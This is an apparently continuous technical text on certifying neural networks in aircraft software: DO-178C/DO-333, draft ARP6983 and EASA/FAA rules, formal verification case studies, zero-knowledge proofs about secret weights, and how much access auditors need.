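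Developers of airborne software usually follow the standard DO-178C. It sets stricter objectives for software whose failure would do more harm, from level D for minor effects to level A for catastrophic ones. Under its predecessor, a developer could offer a proof in place of tests, but according to *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), it was entirely up to the applicant to persuade the certification authority. RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, replaced this with a list of objectives that a proof has to meet.

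A developer can now use proofs for a few certification objectives or as the main evidence for many. Military Embedded Systems describes how proofs can replace unit tests, which run one small piece of code at a time, for programs written in SPARK, a language designed for proof. Four more objectives then apply, because tests also help reveal code that no requirement calls for. Experience at Airbus and Dassault Aviation showed that proofs and reviews together can meet these objectives.

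A proof about source code does not cover compiler errors or faulty connections to the hardware, so developers still have to test the compiled program on the target computer. Collins Aerospace (2019), the successor to Rockwell Collins, told engineers that formal methods eliminate some but not all testing.

### Rules for learned components

These methods rely on features that a neural network lacks, as Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace explains in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). In ordinary software, developers trace each part of the code to a requirement, but no requirement corresponds to a particular weight in a network. Developers also measure how much of the code their tests have run, but tests of a network easily reach 100% coverage without revealing unintended behaviour.

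The industry has not yet finished a replacement. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one, which is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* presentation (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. An analysis of what it lacks for reinforcement learning, a common way to train policies, is due in mid-2027.

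Cofer's outline of an earlier draft has four stages:

1. Define the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the component must work, and collect training data that represent it.
2. Verify the trained network's behaviour between training points, under small input changes and near the edge of the domain.
3. Implement the network with conventional software methods.
4. Show that the implementation keeps the verified properties on the target hardware.

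The last stage matters because, as Szász and colleagues found, a network can behave differently when the precision or order of its arithmetic changes.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed rules but not completed them. EASA (2026) lists draft specifications for trustworthy AI, published in November 2025, and a new draft of its technical guidance, published in June 2026. EASA extended that guidance to reinforcement learning. It also suggests that authorities ask what audit access they need and which evidence they can review themselves, but it does not give a single answer for every system.

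In the United States, the FAA (2024) wants to use existing regulation as far as possible and proceed in small steps. It separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in operation. A proof about one set of weights suits only learned systems. Unmanned Airspace reports that the FAA also plans to use industry standards as they are completed.

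The FAA is also paying for research on harder cases. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, by Paul, Prince and colleagues, works through the safety argument for a level A system with black-box learned components. This report is not FAA policy. Another FAA-published report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

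Cofer proposes making access depend on the stakes. For level D, developers could test the network as a black box and disclose its operating domain, data and basic architecture. For higher levels, they would have to show that the network has no unintended behaviour, using formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data. He limits this second option to simple networks with a few numerical inputs and expects complex ones to fail it for now. This is an engineer's proposal, not a rule, but it fits the technical finding that someone has to read the weights unless the inputs are few enough to enumerate.

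Car makers in the United States, by contrast, certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. No agency has to approve the software before sale, although the regulator can investigate afterwards and order a recall. A car can therefore go on sale before anyone outside the manufacturer and its suppliers has examined its networks. The European Union's system is closer to that of aviation, because an authority must approve each type of vehicle before it can be sold.

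### What EASA and Collins Aerospace checked

EASA and Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on an industrial network in a joint project that ended in April 2023. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the network estimates how much longer mechanical bearings in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so the network controls nothing in flight. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) notes that authorities let operators rely on such monitoring only for maintenance tasks that do not affect safety.

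The project checked three kinds of property. *Stability* and *robustness* limit how far the estimate may move when the inputs change, for ordinary inputs and for inputs near the edge of the operating domain. *Monotonicity* requires the estimate to move in the right direction, so that signs of faster wear do not lengthen a bearing's predicted life.

The requirements in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) apply to all inputs, which was too much to verify at once, so the researchers checked them in small regions around the points of the test dataset. They combined guaranteed bounds on the network's output with a simulation-based search for violations.

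EASA concluded that formal methods can provide evidence for several of its certification objectives, but that the tools need to scale better. The result is weaker than a proof of the original requirements because, as in the ACAS X comparison, some inputs between the test points remain unchecked. Kirov and colleagues left bounding the error this causes to future work. The bearing problem has since become a public test for verifiers, and Ladner and colleagues include three such networks in the 2026 contest.

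Collins also analysed a network closer to a controller, Boeing's planner for avoiding other aircraft. Cofer reports that the verifier Marabou confirmed that the aircraft always turns away, as expected, from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also found a case in which the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Marabou works from the network's weights, so a company that only integrates a supplier's planner could not repeat this analysis unless the supplier shared them.

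### Producing a proof and checking it

A supplier that keeps its weights secret can still run a verifier itself. The buyer then needs a reason to believe the result, such as a proof, which usually takes far less work to check than to find. In 1997, George Necula described *proof-carrying code*, in which a supplier delivers a program together with a proof that it obeys certain rules. The recipient runs a small checker before running the program, and does not have to trust the supplier or the tool that found the proof. EASA applies a similar principle to AI tools in aviation, where a tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

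The checker in proof-carrying code reads the program. For a neural network, the supplier could deliver the list of splits and the straight lines that bound each neuron, so the buyer would not have to search for them. The buyer would still need the weights to confirm that those lines bound the output.

A third party can inspect the network's internals on the buyer's behalf. An auditor can work on the supplier's premises, or an escrow agent can hold a copy of the network and run agreed analyses on it. The buyer receives only the verdict and has to trust whoever produced it.

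The verdict must also identify the network it covers. An auditor can publish a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the file of weights, which in practice changes whenever the file does. The integrator compares this hash with the hash of the installed file. If the device stores its weights encrypted, the device itself has to compute the hash, and the buyer has to trust the hardware that computes it. Each update to the weights needs a new analysis and a new hash.

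### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, use such proofs for guarantees about neural networks. Their system, PANDA, works as follows:

1. The supplier publishes a *commitment* to the weights. It reveals nothing about them, but the supplier cannot later substitute others.
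2. The supplier runs CROWN, the bound-propagation method behind α,β-CROWN, and commits to every intermediate result.
3. The supplier proves that these results follow from the committed weights and that the lines used for each neuron are valid.
4. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment and the public claim.

The third step avoids repeating the search for good lines inside the cryptography, where every operation takes a lot of computation. For a smooth activation such as tanh, the proof only has to compare each line with the curve at four points: the two ends of the interval and the two places where the curve has the same slope as the line.

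The claims have the form "for every input in this box, the output stays within these limits", which many closed-loop proofs need. Suppose a buyer wants to prove that the state in the discrete running example stays between −0.4 and 2. From any state between 0.5 and 1.5, a command between −1.8 and 1 keeps the next state within that safe range. The supplier could prove in zero knowledge that its commands respect those limits, and three similar claims would cover the remaining states. The buyer would then need only the plant's equation to complete the safety proof.

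Zhong and colleagues tested networks on one processor core. The table gives average times for a single claim about one box of inputs.

| Task | Hidden layers | Produce proof | Check proof | Proof size | CROWN alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising digits | 1 × 20 neurons | 23 s | 1.0 s | 3 MB | 0.0001 s |
| Choosing actions for a lunar lander | 2 × 64 | 37 s | 1.5 s | 5 MB | 0.0001 s |
| Recognising digits, ReLU | 3 × 1,024 | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB | 0.44 s |
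| Recognising digits, tanh | 3 × 1,024 | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB | 0.46 s |

The largest networks have 2.9 million weights. An earlier system, FairProof, handled only about 100 because it listed the possible on-off combinations of the neurons. For the large ReLU network, secrecy makes producing the proof about 500 times slower than an ordinary CROWN run.

The lunar-lander network has the same hidden layers as the navigation controllers from the ARCH competition. If a safety proof for a controller of that size needed 10,000 boxes, one core would take about four days to produce the proofs and four hours to check them, and the proofs would fill 50 gigabytes. That is manageable for an aircraft component, especially since the boxes can be processed in parallel. If the plant's equations are public, nothing about the plant has to be proved in secret.

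PANDA proves a claim about a version of the network with rounded numbers, and Zhong and colleagues support the link to the original network only with experiments. They report that a competing system, Azkaban, guarantees its treatment of rounding but produces proofs more slowly. They timed PANDA using versions of the cryptographic protocols that lack the zero-knowledge property, and they expect adding it to increase the times by a small constant factor. PANDA does not hide the network's architecture, and CROWN's bounds may be too loose to prove a true claim.

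The commitment identifies the weights that the proof covers, but the device could still run different ones. *TeleSparse* (2025) addresses a related problem by proving that a particular output came from a network with private weights. If a supplier tied both proofs to the same commitment, a buyer could check that recorded commands came from the certified network. To stop a wrong command, a controller that acts ten times a second would need each proof within a tenth of a second. Checking a sample of commands afterwards is more realistic, but it would expose a substituted network only after the network had been in use.

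Sometimes the buyer has secrets too, such as the operating conditions it wants to test. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for computing the bounds jointly, without the supplier revealing its weights or the buyer its inputs. The method gives the same results as ordinary verification and takes between 0.1 and 200 seconds. But it assumes that both sides follow the protocol, so it offers little protection against a dishonest supplier.

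### How much access an auditor needs

People who study audits of AI systems, including language models, disagree about the same question. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors who can only send queries miss too much. With the weights, auditors can use gradients to search for failures, study the network's internal activity, and retrain it to see whether dangerous behaviour is easy to bring out. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have the training data, documentation and the developer's own test results, which help them decide where to look. They conclude that an audit report should state what access the auditors had.

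*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. The paper emphasises that this access works for any kind of system, avoids some of the risks of deeper access, and shows how the system itself behaves. The last advantage applies to controllers, since queries to an installed controller also capture its rounding errors.

Suppliers have good reasons to resist disclosure. Training can be expensive, and a competitor who obtains the weights can copy the trained network. Zhong and colleagues add that exposed weights help attackers construct harmful inputs and can leak information about the training data. Deeper audits also cost more, since the auditor needs specialists, computing time and secure premises. To address the security objection, Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as analysis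 on the developer's site under a confidentiality agreement.

These objections apply more strongly to publishing the weights than to letting one qualified party examine them. For a low-stakes component, black-box tests with a statistical bound may be sufficient, and they cost less. With a verified safety layer, the proof can be done without the policy's weights. When the safety argument depends on what the policy itself will do, the certifier needs a proof from someone who has read the weights and tests confirming that the installed device runs the same network.
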